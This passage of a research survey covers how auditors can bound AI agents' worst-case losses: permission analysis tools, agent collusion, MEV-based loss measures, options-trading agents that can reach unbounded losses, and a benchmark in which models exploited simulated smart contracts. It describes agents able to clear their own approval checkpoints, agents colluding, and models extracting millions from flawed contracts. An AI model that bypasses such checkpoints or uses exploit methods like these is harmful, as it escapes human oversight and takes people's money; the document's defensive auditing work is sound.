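None of the 19 standard properties concerns money. For the accounts agent, ACaM would record that two tools write to a database, but the standard properties would not distinguish adding a supplier or approving an invoice from saving a note. The language model might propose a suitable extra property. Otherwise, an auditor would have to add the rule that the agent can combine the two actions to pay a supplier that does not exist.

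### Adding context to single operations, or combining many agents

Two other methods work at different scales. AgentSecGraph, from *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026), examines sensitive operations one at a time. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) examines how permissions held by different agents in a company could combine.

| | AgentSecGraph | Least-autonomy analysis |
|---|---|---|
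| Input | Source code and a list of sensitive kinds of operation | A map of the company's resources, their sensitivity, each agent's permissions, and which approvals release what |
| Output | For each operation, the inputs that may affect it and the safeguards around it | Which agents can influence which, what each can reach through others, and which could collude |
| Tried on | 67 public code repositories | One invented company with ten agents |
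| Measured errors | No overall error rate | None |

AgentSecGraph starts from the kind of list that a tool-by-tool audit would use. Cui shows why this list isn't enough by comparing three tools that all run a command on the computer. The first runs whatever the agent supplies. The second replaces the agent's input with a fixed command. The third checks the agent's input against a list of permitted commands. An auditor who looked only for command execution would treat all three alike.

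In the 67 repositories, AgentSecGraph found 23,866 sensitive operations. It found evidence that an outside or agent-supplied input might affect 41% of them, and signs of a safeguard for 13%. The share with evidence of such an input ranged from 84% for operations that write files to 11% for calls to external tools and 2% for browser actions. A low share may mean that inputs rarely affect those operations, or that the program couldn't trace those inputs. So an auditor can't assume an operation is safe just because AgentSecGraph found no input leading to it.

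Cui also reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours in controlled conditions. One was a confirmed vulnerability, another was awaiting disclosure, and safeguards or limits on use kept the other 20 from counting as vulnerabilities. The 22 cases were not a random sample, but they show that an auditor who treats every powerful operation as a danger could raise many false alarms.

Cui's main comparison is less informative. In nine test cases, AgentSecGraph preserved 41 of 45 relevant facts, while a record of the operation alone preserved nine. Each case had five facts, and a record of the operation can contain only one of them, so nine was its maximum score. The test shows that the graph can hold more information, but not how often that information is correct across the 23,866 operations.

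Parisel does not analyze code. The auditor describes the company as a tree, with departments branching into smaller units and then into individual resources. The distance between two actions depends on how far apart their resources are in the tree:

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

Here D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth zero. F ranges from 1 to 2 depending on how sensitive the resources are. Each extra level of depth divides the distance by four. If both actions concern the same resource, the distance is zero.

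One agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads or the two can exchange messages. The analysis keeps this link only if the actions involved are far enough apart to meet a threshold the company chooses. It then assumes that each agent can use the permissions of every agent it can influence, directly or through others. Like Miller's topology-based bound, this errs on the side of caution.

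In one of Parisel's cases, an agent requests the release of a restricted resource and writes the evidence for its request. Another agent reads the evidence and decides whether to grant the request. Neither agent's permissions exceed the company's limit for a single agent, but the requester can influence the decision in its own favor, so the analysis flags the pair.

This result depends on the exact threshold. The two agents' most widely separated actions are 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875 apart, which is exactly the company's threshold. With a threshold of 0.22, the link would disappear, and so would both collusion cases in the example.

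Relying on distance also means the analysis can miss ordinary fraud. In the example company, two actions within the finance department can be at most 2 × 1/32 = 0.0625 apart, well below the threshold. Suppose one finance agent adds suppliers and another approves invoices, and neither has permissions outside the department. The analysis would not link them, however much money they could send to a false supplier. A lower threshold would catch them but would also flag many harmless pairs. Parisel acknowledges that the model doesn't cover financial loss and that its distance measure doesn't distinguish reading a record from deleting it.

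### Costs that come from repetition

An agent can also cause a loss by repeating one harmless action, and a closure does not include losses of this kind. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that can get stuck repeatedly calling a language model or a tool, with each call adding to the bill.

In one project they examined, a program asks a model for a plan and keeps asking until it can read the answer, with no limit on the number of attempts. In a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA, an empty answer causes the program to add a request for a real one to the conversation and call the model again. The conversation therefore grows with each attempt. If it begins with h tokens, the small units of text that models process, and each round adds m more, then n rounds require the model to process

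nh + m × n(n − 1)/2

tokens of input. If h and m are both 1,000, ten rounds use 55,000 tokens and 100 rounds use about 5 million. Ten times as many rounds therefore use about 92 times as many tokens.

Most such loops have an exit, so checking that one exists isn't enough. A loop that ends only when the model produces a usable answer may never end. A cap on one agent's turns doesn't limit the total number of turns if an outer loop can keep restarting that agent. Hou and colleagues built a static analyzer, IAL-Scan, that checks whether a firm limit covers the whole repeated path.

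The analyzer found 340 candidate loops in 6,549 repositories. A language model discarded those that appeared harmless, leaving 74. Reviewers confirmed 68 of these, in 47 projects, for a precision of 91.9%. Of the 68 loops, 65 could run up charges for using a model. The six false alarms all had an effective limit that the analyzer missed.

The researchers looked for missed loops by checking 239 places that two other methods had flagged, and found seven more. IAL-Scan therefore caught 68 of the 75 known loops, though there may be others that no method found. The reviewers confirmed the loops by reading code, so the study does not show how often one has run up a large bill.

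IAL-Scan's static analysis found the same 340 candidates in each of three runs, but its language model discarded different ones, so the tool reported 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops. Without the model, it would have kept all 68 but also given reviewers 272 false alarms. ACaM's results were more stable, with at most 2% of its property values changing between runs.

### What an analysis of the code can miss

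Much of what an agent can do depends on code that the auditor cannot read. ACaM does not cover remote components whose code is unavailable, and Adam and colleagues' analysis stops at shell commands, databases and web services. An auditor can see which website a tool contacts, but not always whether the agent can only read posts there or also publish them. It is safest to assume the agent can do anything its account allows there.

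Even when a tool's code is readable, its effects may not be determined until someone uses it. Adam and colleagues' static analysis program briefly summarizes each tool's effects, for example that the text the tool receives can affect what it sends over the network. They tested the summaries on three tasks, each with a legitimate and a harmful version. Blocking tools based on the summaries stopped all three harmful versions, but also one legitimate version, because the analysis could not determine which folder a tool would write to. When they added sandboxes, which check each file or network operation as it happens, the system made the right decision in all six cases. The test was very small, and the sandboxes work only if the tools' developers install them, though the static analysis can verify that they have.

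ACaM labels a file as internal when the file's location depends on input supplied during use, because treating every such file as secret would cause too many false alarms. It can therefore miss a leak that a more cautious analysis would report.

The tool may also change after the audit. *Exposed by Design* (2026) warns that servers in use may differ substantially from their entries in public registries, and notes that an earlier study of 39,884 code repositories tested no running servers. Adam and colleagues propose remote attestation, in which secure hardware confirms that a server is running the program the auditor analyzed. Somebody would still have to analyze each new version, but this need not be expensive when the agent's code is available. ACaM took an average of 57 seconds and cost about $0.77 per agent.

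Permissions inherited from a user's account are harder to find because they are usually not in the code. AgentSecGraph recovered no information about privileges for any of its 23,866 operations, so the auditor has to examine the accounts directly. It can also be unclear whose permissions should apply, for example when an agent carries out tasks it finds in a user's email.

Other effects pass through people or markets, which have no source code to analyze. An agent without access to the bank could still cause a payment by sending a convincing email to a clerk. Parisel's method can include such a route only if someone knows about it and enters it by hand. For a market, as with bZx, the auditor would also need to know how much money the market currently holds.

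## Putting a money value on the worst reachable outcome

An auditor who knows that an agent can pay a false supplier still needs to know whether the company could lose $5,000 or $400,000, which a closure does not show. Researchers in decentralized finance have worked on the same problem. They first asked whether anyone could drain a contract, and then how much anyone could take at most.

### An adversary's gain and its maximum

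On a blockchain, users' transactions wait in a queue until a miner, who adds new blocks, chooses which transactions to include and in what order. Miners can also insert their own. Researchers called the money a miner could make by doing these things "miner extractable value". Other people can compete for much of it, and it is now usually called maximal extractable value (MEV).

To define it, multiply the number of each kind of token an account holds by the token's price and add up the results. This is the account's wealth. Suppose the blockchain is in state S and an adversary sends a sequence of transactions X. Then

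gain(S, X) = adversary's wealth after X − adversary's wealth before X

MEV(S) = max gain(S, X), taken over all sequences X that the adversary can send from S.

The adversary can always do nothing, so MEV is never negative. Its formula has the same form as the one for harm potential, except that it measures the adversary's gain instead of others' losses.

*Clockwork Finance* (Babel, Daian, Kelkar and Juels, 2021) used this idea to give the first formal definitions of economic security for contracts that work together. It treats an attack as a search for a reachable final state in which the attacker has profited, whether the profit comes from a coding error or from contracts that all work as intended. An insurer of bZx's users had to decide between those two causes, because its policy covered faulty code but not faulty design. It paid the claims because a safety check that bZx's developers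 had written into the code did not work.

MEV describes the state at one moment. Babel and colleagues give the example of a transaction that pays a miner 1 ether now but would pay 10 ether after someone else changes a contract. The MEV of the present state includes only the 1 ether. Finding the best result over all future states would require knowing what everyone else will do.

### Testing what a new contract adds

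Suppose a developer wants to add contracts D to a blockchain in state S. Babel and colleagues call D composable if

MEV(S + D) ≤ (1 + ε) × MEV(S).

Here S + D is the state after the developer has added D, and ε is the tolerance. If ε is 0, the new contracts must not increase what an adversary can extract. If ε is 0.1, they may increase it by up to a tenth.

Their main example is a contract that takes bets on the price of a token. The contract starts with 100 ether. A user stakes another 100 ether and can claim all 200 if, before a deadline, a certain trading pool holds more ether than tokens, which would mean the token's price in the pool is above one ether. Otherwise, the user loses the stake.

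Suppose the pool holds *a* ether and *b* tokens, and *a* is smaller than *b*, so the bet would currently lose. A miner can place the bet and then put every pending sale of ether to the pool ahead of the other trades. If those sales are large enough, the pool briefly holds more ether than tokens and the miner claims the 200 ether. The miner has gained 100 ether that was not available before the developer added the betting contract, so the contract fails the test when ε is 0. If too little ether is available to raise *a* above *b*, the contract adds nothing to MEV and passes, so the same code can pass on one day and fail on another.

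Babel and colleagues state that the bet is safe if the ether available for trading is at most b − a. This threshold is too high. Each sale of ether to the pool takes tokens out, and the product of the two reserves stays at a × b, so the reserves are equal when the pool holds √(ab) ether. A miner needs only slightly more than √(ab) − a ether to win, which is always less than b − a. A developer who relied on the published threshold could approve a bet that a miner can win. The error does not affect the definition of composability.

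The researchers also built software that searches for profitable sequences. In one of the largest recorded trades between two exchanges with different prices, the trader made 76 ether, and the software found that 123 had been available. The researchers also calculated that if the lending service MakerDAO had taken its prices from a Uniswap pool, which it did not, miners could have extracted at least $542,827 in the 20 blocks with the largest forced sales of collateral. An auditor would want this kind of estimate before granting a new permission.

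The software sometimes outputs the condition for an attack to work. For example, it calculated that an attacker could win a vote with a flash loan if x > z − y, where x is the amount available to borrow, y is the capital already voting in favour and z is the capital voting against.

The search slows as the number of transactions grows, because even nine transactions have 362,880 possible orders. The software could search a block completely only if it contained nine or fewer relevant trades. It can prove an upper limit on MEV only for the kinds of inserted transaction that the user has described. If the user leaves out a kind, the true maximum may be higher, just as a missing rule can make a closure too small.

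### What a total can hide

Bartoletti and colleagues accept the idea of a maximum but raise three objections to using the MEV of the whole blockchain as the baseline.

A total leaves out who loses. In one example, an older contract and a new one hold one token each. An adversary can take either token, but taking one makes the other unavailable. The most that anyone can take is one token, with or without the new contract. The new contract therefore passes even when ε is 0, although an adversary can take everything it holds.

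The total also rises when a contract gives money away on purpose. An airdrop, for example, hands out free tokens to anyone who asks. It fails the test when ε is 0, even if it has no connection to any other contract. A larger ε may not help, because (1 + ε) × MEV(S) is still zero when MEV(S) is zero.

The remaining objection is practical, since computing MEV(S) means analyzing every contract on the blockchain, and there may be far too many. If D fails, its developer may also have no way to fix the problem, because the extra money may come from older contracts that the developer does not control.

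### Counting the losses of named victims

Bartoletti and colleagues replace the adversary's gain with the loss of particular victims. The auditor chooses a set of victims V and a set K of contracts that the adversary may call directly. Their measure, local MEV, is

MEV(S, V, K) = max (V's wealth before X − V's wealth after X), taken over all sequences X that call only contracts in K.

Local MEV counts everything the victims lose, even if nobody profits. That suits AI agents, since an agent that misreads an instruction can destroy value without enriching anyone. Victims cannot lose more than they hold, so local MEV lies between zero and their total wealth.

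The worst loss depends on which victims the auditor includes, and adding one can even lower it. In another of the paper's examples, an adversary can cost one contract 99 units. If the auditor adds a second contract to V, the worst loss falls to 95, because the second contract gains 4 in the same attack. A company that audited all its departments together could likewise understate what one of them might lose.

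To test new contracts D, the auditor compares two values of local MEV:

MEV(S + D, D, all contracts) = MEV(S + D, D, D).

On the left, the adversary may call any contract, and on the right only those in D. If the two values are equal, access to the rest of the blockchain does not help anyone harm D. Bartoletti and colleagues call this MEV non-interference. They adapted it from a principle that computer security researchers have studied since the 1980s, which requires that private inputs not affect what outsiders can observe.

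The airdrop now passes, because an adversary can take all its tokens with or without the other contracts. The new contract in the one-token example fails, because an adversary can take its token only after calling the older contract.

A fuller example is an option that pays 10 ether if a token's price reaches 2 ether. The option's price feed is a pool of 600 ether and 600 tokens, where the price is 1 ether. An adversary with 301 ether buys the option for 1 ether and trades the other 300 for 200 tokens. The pool now holds 900 ether and 400 tokens, so the price is 2.25 ether and the option pays out. The adversary then sells the 200 tokens back for 300 ether. The option's local MEV is 10 ether if the adversary can use the pool and zero otherwise, so the option fails.

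A contract can pass the non-interference test and still be unsafe, as the airdrop does, since it can lose everything. Non-interference tests whether other contracts add to the danger, and local MEV measures how large the danger is. *A quantitative notion of economic security for smart contract compositions* (2025), by Priyadarshini and Bartoletti, gives a graded version of the test that measures the extra loss as a share of the victims' wealth. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 exactly when non-interference holds.

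### Adversaries with limited and unlimited wealth

A poorer adversary could not have moved the option's price far enough without a flash loan. Bartoletti and colleagues define local MEV for an adversary with unlimited wealth as the maximum over every amount the adversary might hold. This maximum is still finite, because more money stops helping beyond a certain point and the victims can lose only what they have.

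Giving the adversary more wealth never reduces the possible loss, but it can turn a fail into a pass. Suppose tokens X, Y and Z are each worth one unit. An existing pool holds 6 X and 6 Y, and a developer adds a new pool with 4 Y and 9 Z. An adversary with only 3 X can trade them for 2 Y in the old pool, then trade those for 3 Z in the new pool, so the new pool loses one unit. Without the old pool, this adversary has no Y and can't cause any loss, so the new pool fails the test. The new pool's worst loss is also one unit against a wealthy adversary, but that adversary already has Y and can cause the loss without the old pool, so the new pool passes.

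Nobody can try every sequence, so Bartoletti and colleagues proved conditions that guarantee a pass. New contracts always pass if they cannot lose anything, for example because they hold no tokens. Against an adversary with unlimited wealth, they also pass if they never call the older contracts, or if nothing the adversary does elsewhere can change the results of those calls. Against an adversary with limited wealth, unchanged results guarantee a pass only if tokens also cannot flow from the rest of the blockchain into the new contracts. Otherwise, the adversary might collect tokens elsewhere and use them to attack the new contracts.

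| New contract | What it relies on | Limited wealth | Unlimited wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option | Price from a trading pool | Fails | Fails |
| Option | Price that only its owner can set | Passes | Passes |
| Exchange that trades at an oracle's price | Any price oracle | Fails | Fails |
| Exchange that trades at an oracle's price | Price that only its owner can set | Fails | Passes |
| Trading pool | No other contract | Fails | Passes |
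| Lending pool | Prices from trading pools | Fails | Fails |
| Services that route trades but hold no tokens | Any exchanges | Passes | Passes |

In this table, a contract "passes" if it passes in every state and "fails" if it fails in at least one. A lending pool with owner-set prices and a fixed interest rule also passes against an adversary with unlimited wealth. The results for owner-set prices assume that the owner is not an adversary, so they don't cover someone who steals the owner's keys and sets a false price.

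The lending pool that relies on trading pools fails differently from bZx. A borrower has deposited collateral worth 200 and owes 120. An adversary trades until the collateral appears to be worth only 50. The lending pool's rules then let anyone repay the debt and take the collateral, which is still worth 200 elsewhere. The lending pool's tokens are worth 280 before the attack and 200 afterwards, so it loses 80.

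A contract that passes may later fail, because somebody can add another contract. Bartoletti and colleagues proved that a pass still holds after such additions if the new contracts, and every contract they depend on, behave the same way whichever program calls them. If the adversary has limited wealth, the new contracts must also create no new flows of tokens. Two new contracts that each pass separately may fail when a developer adds both.

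### What carries over to an agent's permissions

An auditor can apply the definition of local MEV to an AI agent almost unchanged. The victims might be the company or its customers, K is the set of tools the agent can call, and X is a sequence of calls. For the accounts agent, the worst loss is still $400,000. Before connecting a new tool, the auditor can compare the worst loss through that tool alone with the worst loss when the agent also has its other tools. If the second figure is higher, the other tools add to the danger of the new one.

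The victims' wealth limits losses less reliably for companies than for smart contracts. A smart contract can lose only the tokens it holds, but a company can lose more than the balance of its accounts. For example, an agent that signs a bad contract or leaks customers' data can leave the company with debts it never budgeted for.

The proofs depend on conditions that most workplaces lack. On a blockchain, the state and the rules are public, and a given transaction in a given state has only one possible result, so a program can calculate where any sequence of transactions leads. A company's clerks and suppliers are less predictable. The auditor can get an upper limit by assuming the worst, for example that a clerk pays whatever the agent asks, but that limit may be so high that it mostly reflects the auditor's caution.

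Office software also tends to violate the condition that contracts treat all callers alike. A payment system may accept instructions from the invoice program and refuse them from everything else. An auditor who checked only the payment system and the programs it depends on could miss a route through the invoice program.

Nothing in an office works like a flash loan, so unlimited wealth is only an analogy there. But the same reasoning applies to other resources an auditor might assume are scarce. For example, someone who can email an agent can send it thousands of messages at almost no cost.

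For use with agents, local MEV would also need to count funds that an adversary freezes in place. It counts only tokens that leave the victims, so an agent that permanently locked a company out of its own account would score zero. Bartoletti and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest a way to close it.

### Worst loss and expected loss

MEV assumes that somebody will take any available profit. This is reasonable on a public blockchain, where many people run programs that look for such profits. It is less reasonable inside a company, where an agent may work for years without taking the worst action open to it.

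*Clockwork Finance* includes a version of MEV that is weighted by probability, for profits that require a miner to produce several blocks in a row. For AI agents, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt the formula that banks use for bad loans. A bank multiplies the probability that a borrower defaults by the share of the debt it would lose and by the amount owed. Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, use

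expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius.

They estimate each factor as follows:

- **Probability.** If each step has a chance h of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful action in T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. With h = 0.004 and 12 steps, this is 4.7%.
- **Severity.** This is the size of the harm multiplied by 1 − ψ, where ψ is the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the chance of then repairing it.
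- **Blast radius.** This is the number of accounts, records or dollars that an action can reach, including through permissions that lie unused until an attack.

Multiplying the averages of the three factors gives too low an answer if the factors rise together. An attacker can raise all three at once by making harmful actions more likely, hiding them from the people who would reverse them, and extending the agent's reach. Nagaraj and Lee illustrate this by simulating 500,000 customer-service agent sessions, about 3% of which come under attack. In an attack, the chance of a harmful action at each step, h, rises from 0.004 to 0.18, so the chance of at least one in 12 steps is about 91%. The recoverable share falls from 85% to 25%, and the reach grows two and a half times.

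Multiplying the factors' averages gives an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true average in the simulation is $1,775. One session in a thousand loses more than $373,084, or 210 times the average. Attacks account for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. Nagaraj and Lee chose these inputs as illustrations, so the dollar figures don't measure real agents' losses. But an average can hide a very large loss in any system where attacks affect several factors together.

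Expected loss also depends on probabilities that are hard to estimate, because serious incidents are rare, attackers change their methods, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Estimating the worst reachable loss doesn't require these probabilities.

Nagaraj and Lee use expected shortfall, a measure that lies between the maximum loss and the average loss. At the 99% level, it is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. It approaches the maximum as that share shrinks and equals the ordinary average when the share includes all cases. Expected shortfall emphasizes extreme losses, but an auditor still needs probabilities to calculate it.

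*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses another formula for expected harm. It multiplies the number of attempted attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the same product for a world without AI assistance. Worst-case audits could use a similar comparison. If a human clerk already has permission to empty the $400,000 account, giving an agent the same permission may change the likelihood of that loss without changing its size.

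### Ranking agents whose worst cases are all enormous

One objection to worst-case figures is that they do not help rank agents if many of the figures are practically unlimited. Suppose one agent can run any command on a company's servers and another can send email in the chief executive's name. An auditor could reasonably estimate the worst-case loss for both as the value of the whole company.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, plotted 12 scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems, using economic impact as a proxy for how severe and lasting each would be. Their highest category is human extinction, and a money value cannot usefully rank the scenarios within it. They also recommend considering every action that an agent's resources could enable. The more thoroughly an auditor does this, the more agents they are likely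 to find with some path to an extreme outcome.

The objection is weaker if the auditor specifies the victims and the period. The most an agent can pay out of one account in a day is finite and differs between agents. The auditor can also ask how much each permission adds to the worst loss, or use expected shortfall to separate agents that still tie. And companies don't always need a ranking. If a company decides that no unsupervised agent should be able to lose more than $10,000, it can reject both the server agent and the email agent without deciding which is worse.

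### Harms without a price

Other harms are hard to express in money. Nagaraj and Lee argue that no defensible exchange rate converts an exposed customer record into dollars or into a breach of regulations. They think choosing a rate would hide a value judgement inside a constant. They also note that later payments can offset a loss of money but cannot make leaked data secret again.

They therefore set a separate limit for each kind of harm. In their simulation, expected shortfall may not exceed $2,500 for financial loss, or 6 points on either the data exposure index or the compliance index. The chance of an irreversible catastrophe may not exceed one in a thousand. These limits are also value judgements, but they are visible, and different people in the company can take responsibility for them.

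Rating scales are another way to avoid prices. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) rates how severe an agent's action was separately from the kind of harm it caused. A privacy harm, for example, might be a draft that someone can still delete or a disclosure that nobody can take back. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated risks from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), using definitions that covered physical, economic, social and institutional harm.

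A single scale for all these harms still contains hidden exchange rates, because somebody had to decide which economic loss is as severe as which physical injury. Ratings are also hard to add, so an auditor can't tell from them whether two harms at level 3 are worse than one at level 4, or whether the value of an agent's work justifies either. Dollar losses are easy to add and compare with profits.

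Even in decentralized finance, where almost everything has a market price, the choice of prices can affect the result. Bartoletti and colleagues hold token prices fixed during an attack, and a contract that passes under one set of prices may fail under another. One of their conditions, which doesn't use prices, is that nothing an adversary does elsewhere can change the results a contract gets when it calls other contracts. An auditor could similarly check whether an outsider can change the records that a medical referral agent uses to make decisions. This check would be useful even if nobody could put a price on a missed diagnosis.

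### Whose money counts

A measure in dollars also gives more weight to victims who have more money. An attack that takes $50,000 from a large company scores higher than one that takes a pensioner's entire savings of $20,000. An auditor who ranked permissions by dollar loss would protect the company first.

Measuring losses as a share of the victims' wealth, as Priyadarshini and Bartoletti do, reverses that order. But the share depends on how the auditor groups the victims. In the lending pool example, the pool lost 80 of the 280 units it held, or 29%. The whole loss fell on the borrower, who had collateral worth 200 and held borrowed tokens worth as much as the debt. The borrower's net wealth therefore fell from 200 to 120, a loss of 40%. If the pool had also held the deposits of a thousand other customers, its percentage loss would have been tiny, but the borrower's would still have been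 40%.

*AURA-Eval* (2026) deals with this by scoring how sensitive or defenceless the victim is, separately from how intense the harm is, how many people or systems the action affects and whether anyone can undo it. An auditor who prefers a money measure can instead calculate local MEV for each group of customers, including those who could least afford a loss. The auditor must choose the groups before seeing the results, because a loss to a group left out will not be measured.

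## Losses that deployed agents and current models can reach

The most an agent can lose depends on its permissions. How much a model could take on purpose also depends on whether it can find a profitable sequence of actions. Researchers have measured the two separately. One group calculated the worst losses that options-trading agents' permissions allow, whichever model makes the decisions. Others have compared models on smart contracts, where every model has the same permissions because anyone may call a contract's public functions. If one model takes more than another, the difference comes from its skill or from the time and software the testers gave it.

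A large loss doesn't always require skill. If the accounts agent ran on a poor model, it could empty its bank account by mistake through a series of routine approvals.

### How one missing option changes the worst loss

An option on a US share gives its buyer the right to buy (a call) or sell (a put) 100 shares at a fixed price, called the strike, until an expiry date. The buyer pays a premium and can lose no more than that. The seller keeps the premium but must trade if the buyer chooses to, and may lose far more.

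Sellers often limit their risk by buying a second option. Traders call each part of such a combination a leg. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, give the example of someone who sells a put with a strike of $100, buys a put with a strike of $95 on the same share, and receives $1 per share overall. If the share becomes worthless, this trader must buy it for $100 but can sell it for $95. The worst loss on 100 shares is

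(100 − 95 − 1) × 100 = $400.

Without the $95 put, the trader still has to buy the shares for $100 each but has no one to sell them to. The worst loss is then

(100 − 1) × 100 = $9,900.

It would be slightly lower if the trader had never bought the $95 put, because they would have saved its price.

The worst loss is almost 25 times larger, although the trader is still betting that the share won't fall. An auditor who checked only which tool an agent used, or whether it was betting on a rise or a fall, would find no difference between the two positions. An ordinary mishap can leave the trade without one of its legs, for example if the broker completes the sale but not the purchase, or if the agent closes the $95 put first.

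That loss cannot exceed $9,900, because a share's price cannot fall below zero. Someone who sells a call without owning the shares has no such limit, because they may have to buy the shares at any price to deliver them. Wang and Saxena call this an unbounded loss. They cite a fund that sold uncovered options on natural gas. After the gas price jumped 18% in 2018, the fund told about 290 clients that their balances were gone and that they might owe more.

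An agent can also lose money on a correct forecast. Options cost more when traders expect large price swings, and traders often expect smaller ones after a scheduled event such as an earnings report. In one of Wang and Saxena's examples, an agent buys a 30-day call while traders expect annual volatility of 80%. If that expectation drops to 25%, the agent loses money unless the share has risen by more than 8.7%, though it can lose no more than the premium.

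### What options agents' permissions allow

Robinhood, a broker with about 27 million funded customers, has announced that all its US customers can let AI agents trade options. To find out what such agents may do, Wang and Saxena searched GitHub and screened 765 projects. They found 215 that use a language model in options decisions or allow one to be used. They also found eight interfaces that brokers provide for agents.

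They scored 26 systems using public code and documentation. These included all eight broker interfaces, two academic systems and all seven open-source projects with at least 20 GitHub stars. The other nine were less popular projects, chosen to cover designs that the rest lacked.

The score for the worst loss depends on how far the agent can act alone and on the riskiest order it can place. Wang and Saxena assumed the most permissive settings that the code or documentation allows, but took into account any restrictions the broker imposes. They then used fixed rules to assign each system one of four grades.

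| Grade | What the agent may do | Worst loss on one contract | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Give advice, or veto trades that other software proposes | None through its own actions | 6 |
| Premium | Buy options | The price paid | 1 |
| Assignment | Sell options backed by cash, shares or another option | Up to 100 times the strike, less the premium | 6 |
| Unbounded | Sell options with no backing | No limit for a call | 13 |

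Of the 26 systems, 22 can place orders, and 17 of these can do so without a mandatory human step. Ten of the 17 have no checkpoint at all. In the other seven, the agent can clear the checkpoint itself, a documented setting removes it, or it is off by default. At the broker tastytrade, for example, an agent needs a confirmation code to trade, but it can request and use the code itself.

Ten of the 13 systems with unbounded losses are among these 17. The other three require a person to approve every order. Wang and Saxena include them because the person may approve an order without noticing that its loss has no limit. For example, a trade that has lost its protective leg can look like a routine sale that earns a premium. Including these three systems is reasonable as a worst-case assumption, given how few of the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a dangerous command. A reader with more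 confidence in human approval would count ten systems instead of 13.

The broker interfaces were the most exposed group, with six of the eight able to reach unbounded loss. Three of those six, from OKX, Public and Webull, have no checkpoint and no limit on orders outside the model. The other two interfaces, from Alpaca and Robinhood, cannot reach it because their brokers do not offer uncovered selling.

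An auditor who read only the agent's code could get the worst loss wrong. Alpaca's interface sends option orders without asking for confirmation, and its code doesn't check whether the agent has the shares or cash to back a sale. But Alpaca's brokerage rejects sales of uncovered options for every customer. Two open-source projects that connect agents to accounts at tastytrade and Charles Schwab also don't check for shares or cash. The worst loss with these projects depends on which kinds of options trading the broker has approved for the account.

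Two systems can get different grades even when they face similar losses. Suppose an agent sells the $100 put for $1 per share and sets aside enough cash to buy the shares. It can still lose $9,900, the same as the trader who lost the protective leg. But a system limited to cash-backed puts is graded "assignment", while one that may sell uncovered options is graded "unbounded". The cash-backed system can lose everything it set aside but cannot put its owner in debt.

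The grades also don't account for how many contracts an agent opens. An agent with $40,000 that may trade only the $400 combination could lose all its money by opening 100 of these combinations. An agent that sells uncovered calls could lose the same $40,000 and also leave its owner in debt to the broker.

Wang and Saxena also graded 18 safeguards, giving full marks only if something outside the language model enforced them. None of the 26 systems got full marks for checking the sources of its text or for comparing market data with an independent feed. Ten of the 22 systems that could place orders enforced a limit before each trade, but a limit on order size does not cap the loss on an uncovered call. Only four calculated and enforced a maximum loss, a control the study recommends. The two best-protected projects each enforced eight safeguards but had only zero and three stars. No broker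 interface enforced more than three safeguards.

Half of the 26 systems can reach unbounded loss, but that share doesn't apply to options agents in general because the researchers chose nine of the systems for their variety. Of the other 17, 11 can reach unbounded loss. The share may be much lower among all 215 GitHub projects, since 136 of them mention Alpaca. Most of those projects may have hardly any users. About 75% have no stars, and 60% appeared in the two weeks around a programming contest that required entrants to trade options. The broker interfaces matter more because each firm's customers can use them.

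The scores describe what the documents allow, but a running system may have more or fewer safeguards. One person scored the first group of systems, and language models helped score the rest. No second person scored them independently. Wang and Saxena found no public report of a loss caused by an autonomous options agent, so the study does not show how often agents lose money.

### How much models can take from smart contracts

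Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench to measure agents' skill and published it through Anthropic in December 2025. It contains 405 smart contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent receives each contract's code and a private copy of the blockchain, and has 60 minutes to make a profit. It starts with a million units of the blockchain's own currency, such as ether, and succeeds if it finishes with at least 0.1 units more.

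This starting balance makes each agent resemble Bartoletti and colleagues' adversary with unlimited wealth, so the result depends mainly on whether the agent can find and use the flaw. All the tests were simulated, so nobody lost money.

Ten models together succeeded on 207 of the 405 contracts, taking a simulated $550.1 million. The models may have learned about many of these attacks during training, so the researchers looked separately at contracts that were attacked after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its reliable knowledge of the world ends. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together succeeded on 19 of these contracts, or about 56%, and the best results on each contract add up to $4.6 million. Opus 4.5 alone succeeded on 13 of 20 contracts and took $3.7 million.

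Xiao and colleagues score agents by the dollars they take because two agents can both succeed on a contract but take very different amounts. On a contract called FPC, GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million because it looked for other places where the same flaw had left money exposed. Both models would get the same score if only success were counted. The $2.4 million gap is more than half of the benchmark's $4.6 million total for recent attacks.

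An earlier benchmark, *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), tested agents on 40 flaws in ordinary software and priced each by its bug bounty, the reward a company had paid the person who reported it. The bounties ranged from $10 to $30,485. A bounty is what a company was willing to pay for a report, which may be far less than an attacker could gain or the victims could lose. SCONE-bench instead measures how much the agent took on a simulated blockchain, but it leaves out any further losses to the victims.

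### Why a few contracts dominate the total

FPC and one other contract, WebKeyDAO, account for 92% of the $4.6 million. The other 17 successes were worth about $370,000 in total, or roughly $22,000 on average. A model that succeeded on all 17 but failed on FPC and WebKeyDAO would have a high success rate but take relatively little money.

Xiao and colleagues found that the amount taken in an attack depended mainly on how much money the contract held at the time. In 48 contracts from 2025, the amount had no meaningful correlation with the complexity of the code or the time between the contract's launch and the attack. A simple flaw can therefore lead to a larger loss than a subtle one if the contract holds more money.

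The researchers also tested Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both models found the same two new flaws, worth a combined $3,694. One was worth about $2,500 at the time of the test, but a model with the same skill could have taken nearly $19,000 a few months earlier, when traders had more money in the relevant markets.

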